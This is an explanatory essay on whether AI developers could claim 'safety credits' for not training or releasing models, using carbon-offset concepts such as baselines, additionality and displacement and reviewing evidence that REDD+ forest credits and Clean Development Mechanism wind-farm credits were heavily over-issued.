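# Credit for not training or releasing an AI system: baselines, additionality and displaced risk

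## What a credit for restraint would measure

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems sometimes decide not to train a model, or to withhold a trained one from the public, and present the decision as a contribution to safety. This is similar to claiming a carbon credit in climate policy, which a landowner can earn by leaving a forest standing. By analogy, a *safety credit* is a formal or informal claim that an act of restraint reduced risk by some amount and should count in the developer's favour. Such claims have mostly been informal so far, such as a paragraph in a policy or a remark in a public argument.

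Suppose a company finishes a powerful model, tests it, decides not to release it and announces that the world is safer. Whether that is true depends on the baseline. The world is no safer than it was a year earlier, before the model existed; if anything, it is less safe, because the model could now be stolen. It is probably safer than it would be if the company had released the model. It is harder to tell whether the world is safer than it would have been without the company's scruples, because the company might have shelved the model anyway to save money, and a competitor may be about to sell something just as capable.

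The answer also depends on whether the company held back from training a model or only from releasing it. A company that never trains a model avoids the risks of training, using and releasing it, and has no weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to copy. But nobody can test a model that doesn't exist, so the size of the avoided harm is a guess. A company that trains a model but does not release it avoids only the risk from outside users. It still carries the risks of *internal use*, which means running the model inside the company, including in testing and research.

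Delay is a different case because the release still happens. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a single AI lab under a regulator and splits the danger into two parts. "State risk" builds up with every month a lab spends at a given level of capability, because a model in use has repeated chances to do harm. "Step risk" comes with each gain in capability, however quickly or slowly the gain arrives. Slower capability research leaves step risk unchanged and adds state risk. In return, safety research has more time to accumulate before each new level, so a delay in which nobody learns anything worsens the outcome in Gan's model.

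### Inventories and credits

Climate accountants faced this problem earlier. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol publishes standards that companies use to count their emissions, and its *Corporate Value Chain (Scope 3) Accounting and Reporting Standard* describes two methods for counting reductions. Under the inventory method, a company adds up its actual emissions each year and compares the total with that of an earlier base year. Under the project method, it compares emissions with a hypothetical scenario without a particular project. The company must report any avoided emissions estimated by the project method separately and may not deduct them from its inventory. A wind turbine maker can publish an estimate of the emissions its turbines avoided by replacing coal power, but it must still report its factories' emissions in full.

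The distinction carries over to AI fairly directly. A developer's risk inventory would estimate the *absolute risk* from the systems it has trained, runs and sells, which is the total with nothing subtracted. This estimate doesn't require a counterfactual. A safety credit is a difference between two courses of events, so calculating it requires a description of both. Suppose a developer's released models carry 10 units of expected harm, and it claims a credit of 12 units for withholding another model. If it could deduct the credit from the inventory, it would report a total risk of minus 2, even though its released models still carried 10 units of expected harm.

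The GHG Protocol is now extending this separation. Its *Actions and Market Instruments Phase 1 Progress Update* (2026) proposes a dedicated "impact statement" for the effects of a company's actions, alongside the inventory. The update is a working paper, not yet a standard, and formal consultation is planned for 2027. A draft table in its Annex F (2025) describes impacts as "not directly fungible" with inventory emissions, unless a particular programme decides to treat them as fungible.

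Neither account is sufficient alone. A company's inventory can fall for reasons unrelated to its own actions. For example, when a government cleans up the electricity grid, every firm's reported emissions from power drop. A developer's risk inventory could shrink in the same way if software makers patched the flaws its models can exploit. Credits are open to what the GHG Protocol calls "cherry picking", in which companies report the products that reduced emissions and leave out those that raised them. A developer would be doing the same if it publicised one withheld model and didn't mention three it had released.

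The parallel with emissions accounting is limited because an operator can meter the gas leaving a chimney, whereas even an inventory of AI risk would consist of estimates. I think most accountants would agree that this strengthens the case for separate accounts, since a credit adds uncertainty about what would otherwise have happened to the existing uncertainty about the actual risk.

### Baseline, additionality, displacement and permanence

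A *baseline* is the course of events against which someone measures a reduction, usually what would have happened without the act. In Gan's model, the baseline is "full speed", where the lab puts 50 percent of its computing power into more capable models, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. Gan assigns this course a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, as a scenario rather than an estimate. Shifting computing power from customers to safety research, with most of the effort early on, lowers the chance by 24 percentage points, to 51 percent. If full speed carries a 25 percent chance instead, the same sacrifice by customers lowers it by only 11 points, to 14 percent. Changing the assumed baseline therefore cuts the gain by more than half. The lab in this example doesn't withhold any system, but a credit for doing so would depend on the baseline in the same way.

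A reduction is *additional* if it would not have happened without the credit or, on broader definitions, without the decision that earns the credit. The GHG Protocol lists eight definitions, which differ in what they remove from the hypothetical case used for comparison. In the broadest, from the International Organization for Standardization, an effect is additional if it would not have occurred without its cause. The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, which sets quality criteria for carbon credits, uses a narrower definition, under which the reduction must depend on the incentive that credit revenue created. Nobody pays for AI restraint, so no withheld model could qualify today on the narrow definition, unless a good reputation counts as revenue. The broad definition is the usable one for AI. It still excludes, for example, a model that the company dropped because it cost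 too much to run or because the law forbade its release.

*Displacement* is harm or risk that others add because one party held back; carbon markets call it leakage. The GHG Protocol gives the example of a company that cuts its business travel. The company's reported emissions fall, but the effect on the atmosphere depends partly on whether another passenger takes the empty seat. With AI, customers who wanted the withheld model may go to a competitor with weaker safeguards, or the competitor may launch its own model sooner to fill the gap in the market.

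If a competitor would have released an equivalent model anyway, its release is an *independent arrival*. The restraint did not cause it, so it should not count as displacement. It also reduces the harm the withheld release would have added, because once the rival model is on sale, people who want to misuse such a model already have one. Suppose a rival would have launched in month five regardless, but launches in month three because the restraint left it without a competitor. The extra harm in those two months is displacement, and the rival's presence from month five onwards belongs in the baseline. Several developers now include a competitor baseline in their safety frameworks, the published policies on which capabilities call for which safeguards.

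*Permanence* concerns how long a reduction lasts. A forest that earned carbon credits can burn down. A withheld model can leak, or its owner can decide to release it. Even a company that decides not to train a model can reverse that decision while it still has the chips and staff. A credit therefore needs to cover a stated period, and a promise to withhold a model for a year should earn no more than one year's credit.

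### The size of the credit

The Integrity Council defines a carbon credit as the difference between emissions in the baseline and emissions under the activity, adjusted for leakage. A safety credit can take the same shape:

C = q × H × (1 − d)

Here C is the credit, and q is the probability that the developer would otherwise have gone ahead. H is the expected harm that releasing the system would have added, and d is the *displacement rate*, the displaced risk as a share of the risk the restraint removed.

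H measures *marginal risk*, the risk a system adds relative to a stated baseline. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends basing misuse thresholds on expected harm, and separates the harm that would occur without AI from the harm that AI adds. To calculate a credit, the assessor must also subtract the harm that other developers' models would have made possible anyway.

In an invented example, a company withholds a model that it could have sold for 12 months. The model would have added 1 unit of harm a month for the first 4 months. An independent rival then arrives, so the model would have added only 0.25 units a month for the remaining 8 months. Some added harm remains because a second supplier still brings in some new users and may have different weaknesses. The chance that the company would otherwise have released the model is one half, and the displacement rate is 0.3.

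| Step | Calculation | Units of harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gross claim, ignoring everyone else | 12 × 1 | 12 |
| Allow for the independent rival (H) | 4 × 1 + 8 × 0.25 | 6 |
| Allow for the chance of no release anyway (q = 0.5) | 0.5 × 6 | 3 |
| Allow for displacement (d = 0.3) | 3 × 0.7 | 2.1 |

The gross claim is almost six times the credit because the corrections multiply, though none is large on its own. An assessor who reduces H for the rival's arrival and then counts the same arrival in d would deduct it from the developer's credit twice.

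The result depends heavily on *lead time*, the period between one developer having a capability and others having an equivalent. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios and policy proposals about advanced AI, puts the leading country's lead over its closest rival at four to eight months, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). If the rival in the example needed eight months instead of four, H would rise to 9 and the credit to 3.15.

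Delay avoids less harm than its length suggests. If the company postpones its launch by 4 months and still withdraws the model on the original date, it avoids 4 of the 6 units in H. If it sells the model for a full 12 months after the late launch, the harm comes to 3 units over a longer period, so it avoids only 3. After the rival arrives, each further month of waiting avoids a quarter of a unit.

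When d is 1, others have replaced all the harm that the restraint removed, and the credit is zero. Above 1, the credit is negative. With d at 1.4 and the other numbers unchanged, C is 0.5 × 6 × (−0.4), or −1.2 units, which means the company's restraint has increased total harm. This could happen if its would-be customers moved to a model with far weaker safeguards. The company's own inventory would not show the increase, because the added harm would be counted in someone else's.

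All three inputs are hard to obtain. The developer knows more about q than anyone else and has a strong incentive to overstate it. For coal and oil, economists can estimate d from elasticities, which measure how strongly supply and demand respond to price. H may depend mostly on a rare catastrophe whose probability nobody has measured. If a developer publishes only C, readers can't see the three judgments used to calculate it.

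### Proposals for AI credits and permits

No government, registry or company appears to issue credits for AI models left untrained or unreleased, and no detailed proposal for one has come to light. Researchers have proposed several related instruments, most of which don't require estimating what would have happened without them.

Permits are the best developed. In a cap-and-trade system, an authority fixes a total, hands out or sells allowances that add up to it, and lets companies trade them. The scenario *AI 2040*, which AI Futures Project recommends rather than predicts, includes such a system for computing hardware and robots. According to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), governments in the scenario auction permits to build them, and holders can trade the permits freely. The commentary *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes the scenario's figures for 2032, which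 include an American cap of 80 million robots and 5 billion chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, with robot permits at around $200,000 each.

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes allowances for the computation companies use to run their models. Its aims are lower energy use and better access for small firms and academics, not protection from dangerous capabilities. It also describes "grandfathering", in which a company's free allowances depend on its past emissions. Applied to AI, that rule would penalise a developer for holding back before the scheme began.

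An authority that issues permits has to count what each company has built or used, which is inventory accounting, but unlike one that issues credits, it doesn't have to estimate what the company would have done otherwise. However, under a binding cap, voluntary restraint does little to lower the total. If one company stays below its allowance and sells the remainder, the buyer uses it and the total stays the same, so the displacement rate within the cap is 100 percent.

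Other proposals act on risk itself. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that third-party assessors enforce a maximum level of risk for each company, such as a 1 percent existential risk per month. This would limit absolute risk, but a company would earn nothing by staying far below the limit. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that developers pay mandatory fees to a government indemnity programme, based on experts' estimates of each developer's risk. A developer that withheld a dangerous model might then pay less. That would reward restraint in a sense, but the reward would be for lower estimated risk, not for a claim about harm avoided. Bornstein and Bedi also suggest a deposit that a developer would get back, with interest, if its model caused no safety issues within a set period. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) surveys other market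 mechanisms: insurance, auditing, procurement and due diligence.

The closest thing so far to a safety credit is a proposed rule for counting computation. Some laws base developers' duties on how much computation they used to build a model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its training exceeds 10^25 operations. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues that developers should be able to exclude work done only to reduce risks to society, such as filtering child sexual abuse material from training data or testing a model for national security risks. Without this exemption, the computation used for such work could push a developer over a legal threshold.

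The exemption covers only work that does not also make the model more capable. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that this line is hard to draw and that companies may present ordinary development as safety work, so they would have developers justify each exemption in a report that an auditor can check. Still, the exemption applies to computation that a developer actually used, which an auditor can trace in records. A developer that trains nothing has no computation to exempt, so it would get nothing from the rule.

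## Avoided deforestation credits: baselines and control groups

Credits for leaving a forest standing depend on a baseline, as a credit for withholding an AI model would. But there are many forest projects, and researchers have been able to check their claims.

The forest schemes are called REDD+, short for reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation. Each credit represents one tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the atmosphere, and companies buy credits to offset their own emissions. The largest certification scheme in the voluntary market is the Verified Carbon Standard, run by Verra. About 150 million REDD+ credits were traded in 2021, according to figures in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023).

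### How a project earns credits

Under Verra's older methodologies, land can enter a project only if it has been forested for at least ten years. The project area therefore has almost no past clearing from which to estimate future loss. Instead, the developer chooses a *reference region*, which should face similar pressure from farmers, loggers and roads, and measures how much forest it lost in the past, often over ten years. The developer then uses the average or trend of that loss to project deforestation in the project area. This projection is the baseline, and it usually stays fixed for ten years.

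Once the project is running, the developer subtracts the forest loss seen in satellite images of the project area from the baseline and converts the difference into tonnes of carbon dioxide. Part of this total is then deducted for displacement, such as a farmer clearing land next door instead, and part goes into a *buffer*, a reserve of unsold credits that covers forest lost later. After an independent assessor verifies the figures, the programme issues the remaining credits.

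The table shows one year of an invented 100,000-hectare project. The project's reference region lost 1 percent of its forest a year, but similar forest without a project lost only 0.4 percent.

| Step | With the reference region | With similar forest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected loss | 1,000 ha | 400 ha |
| Observed loss in the project | 200 ha | 200 ha |
| Avoided loss | 800 ha | 200 ha |
| At 250 tonnes of CO2 per hectare | 200,000 t | 50,000 t |
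| After a 10% deduction for displacement | 180,000 t | 45,000 t |
| After 15% goes into the buffer | 153,000 credits | 38,250 credits |

The project halved deforestation, but the developer can sell four times as many credits as the project earned. Both deductions are percentages of the inflated figure, so they don't correct the error.

The buffer is for permanence. If a fire destroys trees behind credits already sold, the programme cancels buffer credits to make up for the loss. TREES, a standard for whole countries and regions, sets aside between 5 and 25 percent of credits, according to *Observations in Relation to Category Assessment REDD+/JREDD* (2024), in which the Integrity Council (ICVCM) explains its decisions on forest methods. The Council requires individual projects to monitor the forest and compensate for losses for at least 40 years. TREES doesn't require monitoring after a government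 leaves the programme, and instead cancels that government's remaining buffer credits. Some of the Council's experts questioned whether anyone could know in advance that the reserve would be large enough. The Council had a third party rerun the programme's calculations with different assumptions, and concluded that the buffer would probably last in practical scenarios.

Any error in the baseline also affects the buffer. In the invented project, the buffer holds 27,000 credits, but each one represents only a quarter of a tonne of avoided emissions, so cancelling all of them would make up for 6,750 tonnes.

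### The choice of reference region

A developer earns more credits by choosing a reference region that lost more forest. The four older Verra methodologies limit this choice to different degrees. Two generally require conditions within 10 percent of those in the project area, a third allows 20 percent, and the fourth, VM0009, sets no numerical limit. Project 934 in the Democratic Republic of Congo used VM0009, with a reference region about 650 kilometres away. West, Bomfim and Haya (2024) note in *Methodological issues with deforestation baselines compromise the integrity of carbon offsets* that this region appears to have more people and to be closer to major markets than the project area.

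A nearby region can be a poor baseline too. Project 958 in Peru drew its reference region from land just outside its boundary. Swinfield, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, found that places in that region took an average of 13.8 hours to reach, compared with 25.5 hours for places in the project area. Forest covered 78 percent of the region at the start of its measurement period and 95 percent of the project area when the project began. People tend to clear accessible forest first, so the region would probably have lost more forest than the project area regardless of what the project did.

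The same bias appeared across all 17 projects that had published maps of their reference regions. During the projects, these regions lost a median of 0.69 percent of their forest a year, compared with 0.41 percent in control areas the researchers had matched to the projects. With so few projects, this gap could be due to chance, but the differences in access and forest cover were statistically significant.

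Developers can also choose how to project the losses. West, Bomfim and Haya built seven alternative baselines for each of four projects, using the rules of all four methodologies. On average, a project's highest baseline was more than 14 times its lowest. For one Brazilian project, the expected loss by 2018 ranged from 363 to 8,713 hectares, and the official baseline was 4,547. Part of the spread came from maps that predict where people will clear forest next. Two mapping algorithms, both acceptable under the rules, produced very different predictions for the same land. Of the 28 alternative baselines, 23 were lower than the project's official baseline.

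Swinfield and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the reference region and the forecast in the 17 projects by changing one part of the calculation at a time. Independent methods gave an avoided loss of 0.18 percent of the forest a year, compared with the certified figure of 0.95 percent. The choice of reference region accounted for about 57 percent of the gap and the forecasting for about 78 percent. These add up to more than 100 percent because differences in satellite data partly offset them. The split is rough, but it suggests that a rule about reference regions alone would leave much of the gap.

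### Synthetic controls

A forecast can also fail because conditions change after the developer makes it. Between 2004 and 2012, the Brazilian government's policies greatly reduced deforestation in the Amazon. Thales West and his co-authors studied 12 projects there in 2020 and found that the baselines overstated the projects' effects. Mongabay's *REDD+ carbon and deforestation cuts in Amazon overestimated* (2020) explains that the baselines did not properly account for the reductions the government had achieved separately. The projects were in effect earning credits for reductions that public policy had produced.

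West and his co-authors replaced the forecasts with *synthetic controls*, which are weighted mixes of places without a project, chosen to match the project site's deforestation before the project began. Suppose a site lost 0.38 percent of its forest a year before its project, while two areas without projects, A and B, lost 0.5 percent and 0.2 percent. A mix of 60 percent A and 40 percent B matches the site, since 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.38. After the project starts, A loses 0.8 percent a year and B loses 0.3 percent, so the mix loses 0.6 percent. If the project site loses 0.45 percent, the project's estimated effect is a reduction of 0.15 percentage points a year.

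In a real study, the mix has to match the site's losses year by year and resemble the site in other ways, such as the pressure on surrounding land. The mix has an advantage over a forecast because the same changes in government and beef prices affect A, B and the project. If a new law cuts deforestation everywhere, it also cuts the loss in the mix, so the project gets no credit for the law's effect.

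In the 2023 study, West and colleagues applied the method to 27 projects in Peru, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Tanzania, Zambia and Cambodia. Some projects had several sites, which made 31 in total. The researchers dropped five sites for which they could not build a good enough match. Of the remaining 26, six showed some evidence of reduced deforestation. These six included half of the Peruvian sites but none of the African ones.

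The credit estimates cover the 18 projects that had published enough information about their baselines. The projects' own forecasts implied up to 89 million credits by 2020. The synthetic controls supported 5.5 million, or 6.2 percent of that (6.1 percent in the version published in *Science*). Buyers had already used 14.6 million credits to offset their emissions, almost three times what the synthetic controls supported.

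### The rebuttal

*Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects* (Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues, 2023) called for the *Science* paper to be retracted or heavily revised. Six of its 11 authors worked at Space Intelligence, a company that makes forest maps, and another sat on a Verra advisory group. Several of their objections are still specific enough to check.

Two of the criticisms concern arithmetic. West and colleagues compared their estimates with the 89 million credits that projects had forecast, although the projects received about 65 million. They also counted clearing from before the projects began when converting hectares into credits. Mitchard and colleagues calculate that correcting both errors raises the supported share from 6.1 to 9.8 percent, which still leaves about nine in ten credits unsupported.

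The objection to the satellite data could matter more. West and colleagues used a worldwide dataset called Global Forest Change. If such a dataset detects a share *R*d of real clearing and wrongly marks a share *R*f of standing forest as cleared, the measured difference between a project and its control is the true difference multiplied by (*R*d − *R*f). A field study in drier parts of Africa put these shares at 0.19 and 0.08, so the dataset would register only 11 percent of a project's true effect there. The dataset makers' own figures for wet tropical forest are 0.83 and 0.002, so it would register 83 percent there. The objection therefore weakens the finding of no effect in Africa much more than the findings for wet forests.

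Mitchard and colleagues also criticise the comparison areas. Three of the four places used in the synthetic control for Project 934 were in savanna woodland, and the fourth, in rainforest, was over 600 kilometres from the project. None contained a logging concession, although the project was meant to stop one from becoming active. The developer and its critics thus both relied on distant land to estimate what would have happened at the project site.

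The results were also fragile. Of 30 sites, 24 failed at least one of two stricter tests of whether the controls had tracked the projects beforehand. When Mitchard and colleagues removed a filter that favoured control areas with similar deforestation in their surroundings, the outcome reversed at seven sites. One Colombian project went from 7,000 hectares less deforestation than its control to 2,500 hectares more. This is a good reason to distrust the estimate for any single project, but it doesn't show that the projects earned their credits. Mitchard and colleagues accept that some may have issued too many.

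### Matched pixels

Guizar-Coutiño, Jones and colleagues (2022) found a more favourable result in *A global evaluation of the effectiveness of voluntary REDD+ projects*. They sampled satellite pixels, each about 30 metres across, inside 40 projects and paired them with pixels outside them. The pixels in each pair were in the same country and type of ecosystem, and had similar elevation, slope, and distances to a town and to recent clearing. Every pixel had to have been undisturbed for at least ten years before the project started, as Verra's rules require for project land.

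Over the first five years, deforestation in the projects was 47 percent lower than in the matched pixels (95 percent confidence interval: 24 to 68 percent). This result and the finding that only 6 percent of credits were real can both be true because the two percentages have different denominators. Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues divided the reduction by the loss in the matched forest, whereas West and colleagues divided it by the reduction the projects had claimed. The invented project above cut deforestation by 50 percent, but this justified only a quarter of its credits.

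The reductions were small in absolute terms. Together, the 40 projects saved 66,754 hectares of forest in five years, about 0.8 percent of their area. Seven projects in countries with high deforestation accounted for about three-quarters of the saved forest but only a fifth of the total area. West and colleagues considered their own estimates for Peru and Africa to be of similar size, but they had too few sites to rule out chance.

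Some differences in method remain. Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues left out dry forests, where the satellite data are weakest, and averaged over many projects rather than testing each one. They matched pixels on conditions that predict deforestation, while the synthetic controls also had to reproduce past rates of loss. For the Brazilian projects from the 2020 study, the pixel method showed reductions at 11 of 12 sites, whereas the synthetic controls had shown no benefit at most of them. Whether a project appears to have worked can therefore depend on the method used.

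Later studies have checked the claims of more projects. *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used synthetic controls for 52 projects in 12 countries. Eos, a science magazine, reports that preserved forest backed 13.2 percent of the credits. *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects* (Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues, 2026) improved the earlier matching and compared 23 projects with their claims. Swinfield and colleagues combined six evaluations of 44 projects.

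| Evaluation | Comparison | Projects | Share of the claim supported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| West and colleagues, 2023 | Synthetic controls | 18 | 6% |
| Tang and colleagues, 2025 | Synthetic controls | 52 | 13% |
| Swinfield and colleagues, 2026 | Six evaluations combined | 44 | 9% |
| Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues, 2026 | Matched plots | 23 | 26% |

These results are not independent, because the combined evaluation includes data from the other three research groups and West is one of its authors. A few very large projects also dominate the totals. Excluding the nine biggest issuers raises the share in the combined evaluation from about 9 to 25 percent. Three projects in that evaluation had claimed less than they achieved. Most of the 44 projects did slow deforestation, and Julia Jones, a co-author, warns in the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection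 of tropical forests* that a project with bad credits is not necessarily a bad project.

The newer studies also tested two of the industry's objections. One was that public datasets miss clearing. Swinfield and colleagues compared a European satellite dataset with the maps that developers had made for their own projects, and found that the European data showed more deforestation inside the projects, a median of 0.26 percent a year against 0.17 percent. This is evidence against the objection, but it only partly answers Mitchard and colleagues, because they criticised a different dataset and the developers' documents did not report the loss in reference regions.

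The other objection is that researchers overlook local threats, such as insecure land rights, that both increase deforestation and attract projects. Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues calculated how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to explain the gap between the avoided deforestation that projects claimed and what they achieved. The strongest factor they could measure was travel time to the nearest town. A hidden factor just as strong would still leave 13 of the 23 projects overclaiming, and one three times as strong would leave six. Hidden threats could explain the gap at some projects, but they are unlikely to explain most of it.

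### Displacement to nearby land

Displacement is easiest to look for close to the project, where a farmer could move to the next valley. Under Verra's current rules, developers obtain a baseline for both the project and the surrounding *leakage area*, so clearing above the expected level in the leakage area can reduce the project's credits.

Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues (2022) compared deforestation within 10 kilometres of each project before and after it began. In the first five years, deforestation rose significantly around three of the 40 projects and fell around two. Among the 24 projects with at least eight years of data, it rose around one and fell around four. This is fairly good evidence against large local displacement, but the comparison can still miss some displacement, because a general fall in deforestation could hide clearing that had moved out of the project.

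A 10-kilometre belt also misses displacement through market prices or by a logging company that moves to another province. If clearing moves into the control areas, the project looks more effective than it was. The evaluations above may therefore overstate the projects' benefits.

Programmes that cover a whole country avoid part of this problem, since clearing that moves from one province to another still counts towards the national total. Clearing that moves to another country is not counted. TREES also accepts individual regions until the end of 2030, with a deduction that depends on how much of the country they cover.

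### Baselines for whole jurisdictions

Under VM0048, the methodology Verra released in late 2023, developers no longer choose a reference region. According to Verra's *Activity Data Availability*, Verra collects historical data for a whole jurisdiction, such as a Brazilian state, maps the risk of deforestation and spreads the expected loss across the map. If the expected loss for a state is 50,000 hectares a year and 300 of those fall inside a project, the project's baseline is 300 hectares a year. In May 2026, Verra announced the outside firms that would make new maps, including Space Intelligence (Verra, 2026). Swinfield and colleagues consider this a substantial improvement because the mapmakers have no direct financial stake in the number of credits.

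Developers still choose where to put the project. A developer who knows that the government plans to protect a forest the map rates as high-risk could earn credits for preventing clearing that was never going to happen. The Integrity Council judged this problem limited, because projects take years of effort to set up and Verra revises the baseline after the first crediting period. The Council adds that if a project is within a government programme, too many credits in one place would mean too few in another.

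The baseline is also still a historical average, so it gives too few credits when deforestation is rising and too many when it is falling for other reasons. The Council found no systematic decline in tropical countries that was unrelated to carbon payments or to policies against deforestation. When a government runs the programme, a fall caused by its own policies may be what the credits should reward, but for a private project such a fall recreates the Brazilian problem, at least until Verra revises the baseline. Swinfield and colleagues note that actual losses in jurisdictions without a programme have differed from predictions based on historical averages by as much as 100 percent.

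In November 2024 the Council approved three methods for its quality label, the Core Carbon Principles: VM0048, TREES and a second Verra framework, which is for government programmes. S&P Global reported at the time that no existing REDD+ project credits met the standard. Fuessler, a member of the Council's expert panel, stepped down and wrote that the three methods fell short of the Council's own criteria on additionality, quantification and permanence (Fuessler, 2024).

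The Council later declined to approve a separate TREES method for heavily forested places with little past deforestation. Programmes had already issued 58.4 million credits under it, none of them eligible for the label, according to Eco-Business's *ICVCM approves another carbon credit standard, mangrove restoration rules as high integrity*. To be approved, the method must require evidence that past emissions significantly underestimate likely future ones. Of the forest cases, this method is the closest to crediting a withheld AI model, because there is little past harm to extrapolate from and the credit depends on a threat that has not yet appeared.

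The Council had predicted the first labelled credits for early 2025, but in April 2026 Calyx Global's *VM0048 after two years* (2026) still described the first VM0048 credits as about to be issued. In June, Verra approved its first government-led programme, according to Carbon Pulse's *Verra approves first jurisdictional and nested REDD+ carbon programme* (2026).

Swinfield and colleagues would go further and issue credits only after comparing a project with untreated forest over the same period. This wouldn't delay payment, since programmes already wait for measurements from inside the project. But West and colleagues warned in 2023 that suitable control areas may not exist or may disappear over time, and that someone could degrade them on purpose to make a project look better.

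### What made the test possible

Researchers could check these credits because dozens of projects had made the same kind of promise under similar rules, and plenty of similar forest had no project. Satellite records also covered land inside and outside the projects, starting before the projects began. Even so, matching failed for 10 of the 50 projects that Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues considered in 2022. An assessor of a withheld AI model would have only a handful of comparable developers to study, and none would be an untreated control because they watch and respond to one another.

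## Wind farms and refrigerant gas: tests of additionality

Researchers checked the forest credits years after the projects began, whereas the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a United Nations offset programme, tried to screen out non-additional projects before issuing credits. Governments created the CDM under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol so that industrialised countries could meet part of their emission targets by paying for reductions in developing countries. A regulated company that bought a credit could emit one more tonne of carbon dioxide. If the project would have gone ahead anyway, nothing offset that extra tonne.

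The programme, which no longer accepts applications, was the largest of its kind. *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?* (Calel, Colmer and colleagues, 2025) puts its total by 2030 at 10.65 billion credits, roughly equal to the combined emissions of the United States and Europe in 2019.

### What applicants had to prove

The Clean Development Mechanism's *Tool for the demonstration and assessment of additionality* (2012) automatically treats a project as additional if it is the first of its kind in its country. Other applicants first list realistic alternatives to the project, including the same project without credits, and remove any that are illegal. If only the project itself remains, the law already requires it and it is not additional. However, an illegal alternative can stay on the list if the applicant shows that violations are widespread and the authorities systematically fail to enforce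 the law. Even after confirming that a law is poorly enforced, an assessor can't easily tell whether a particular company had already decided to obey it.

The applicant then does an investment analysis. For a wind farm, this typically means calculating the internal rate of return, which is the yearly return implied by the expected costs and income. The project qualifies if the return without credits is below a benchmark and the return with credits is above it. The benchmark might be the interest rate on government bonds plus a premium for risk.

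Suppose a wind farm costs $50 million, will run for 20 years and must beat a benchmark return of 12 percent. Its developer privately expects a net income of $7 million a year, a return of 12.7 percent, and would build it without credits. In the application, the developer forecasts weaker winds and an income of $6 million, which lowers the return to 10.3 percent. Applicants must also show that the project still misses the benchmark under other realistic assumptions, but even raising the forecast income by 10 percent gives a return of only 11.8 percent. Adding $1 million a year from credits raises the return to 12.7 percent, so the project appears to need the credits.

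The rules offer some protection against this. Applicants must use standard market figures where possible and publish enough detail for a reader to reproduce the calculation. The UNFCCC, the UN's climate body, does not let them keep information used to determine additionality confidential. But according to Calel and colleagues, applications often relied on subjective arguments or left out the underlying data.

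An applicant can use a barrier analysis instead, even after failing the investment test. The applicant must identify a barrier, such as a lack of trained workers or private finance, that would stop the project without credits but leave at least one alternative possible. The evidence can be a market survey, official statistics or a written opinion from an industry expert. This evidence can show that trained workers are scarce in the region, but it may not show that the applicant has already hired some.

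For the last test, a check on common practice, the applicant surveys similar projects in the country. If there are any, it explains what advantage they had that its own project lacks, such as a subsidy. The survey leaves out other CDM projects, so wind power can look rare because the programme has already supported most of it. If 90 of a country's 100 wind farms have credits, the survey covers only the other ten.

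Three bodies reviewed each application: an authority in the host country, an independent verifier that the developer chose and paid, and the CDM's Executive Board. Worldwide, host countries approved about 65 percent of applications, verifiers forwarded nearly all of those, and the Board approved over 95 percent of the requests it received. At a seminar in Mumbai, a senior official of India's authority, who also chaired the Executive Board at the time, said that the authority took the "project developer at his word" on additionality, according to a leaked diplomatic cable quoted by Calel and colleagues.

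### Indian wind farms

To estimate how many credited wind farms in India would have been built anyway, Calel and colleagues looked for less attractive farms that were built without credits, rather than working out each credited farm's profits. If a small wind farm in a poor location was worth building without credits, a larger one in a better location should have been too.

A credited farm counted as clearly non-additional if an uncredited farm from the same state and year was no larger, no windier and no closer to the grid. Larger farms spread their planning costs over more turbines, windier sites produce more power, and shorter grid connections cost less. Farms in the same state and year also received the same price for their electricity. For example, a credited 91.8-megawatt farm opened in Jangi, Gujarat, in 2011. An uncredited 7.5-megawatt farm opened ten miles away that year, with less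 wind and a grid connection three miles longer.

The researchers had data on 1,346 wind farms, 476 of which had registered for credits. They classed 257 of the registered farms as clearly non-additional. Those 257 accounted for about 27 million of an estimated 53 million credits.

Calel and colleagues call this a lower bound, because the test misses a non-additional farm if nobody built a worse one nearby in the same year. But "at least half" is less secure than that term suggests, because it assumes the farms were alike in other respects. If the credited farms had hidden costs, some may have needed the money. When the researchers required the uncredited farm to be worse by a factor of at least 1.2 on all three measures, doubtful credits fell to 16 million, about 30 percent of the total. With a factor of two, they fell to a little over 5 million.

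Another check supports the method. About 200 approved applications didn't match any wind farm in the data, possibly because the developers found the projects unprofitable even with credits. If large farms on good sites often had serious hidden costs, many of these unmatched projects would have met the criteria for being clearly non-additional. Only 6.8 percent did, compared with 54 percent of the credited farms that developers built.

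The researchers also compared the CDM with a lottery that assigned credits to wind farms at random. In 996 out of 1,000 draws, the lottery gave fewer credits to clearly non-additional projects than the CDM did. They attribute this to India's authority favouring large farms in windy places because these did the most for its development goals. Such farms were also the most likely to be profitable without credits. The researchers also found 124 wind farms that developers had built after unsuccessful applications for credits.

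### Results across project types

*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects in the CDM and other programmes. The projects had received almost a billion credits, about a fifth of all those issued. Probst and colleagues estimate that less than 16 percent of these credits represented real reductions.

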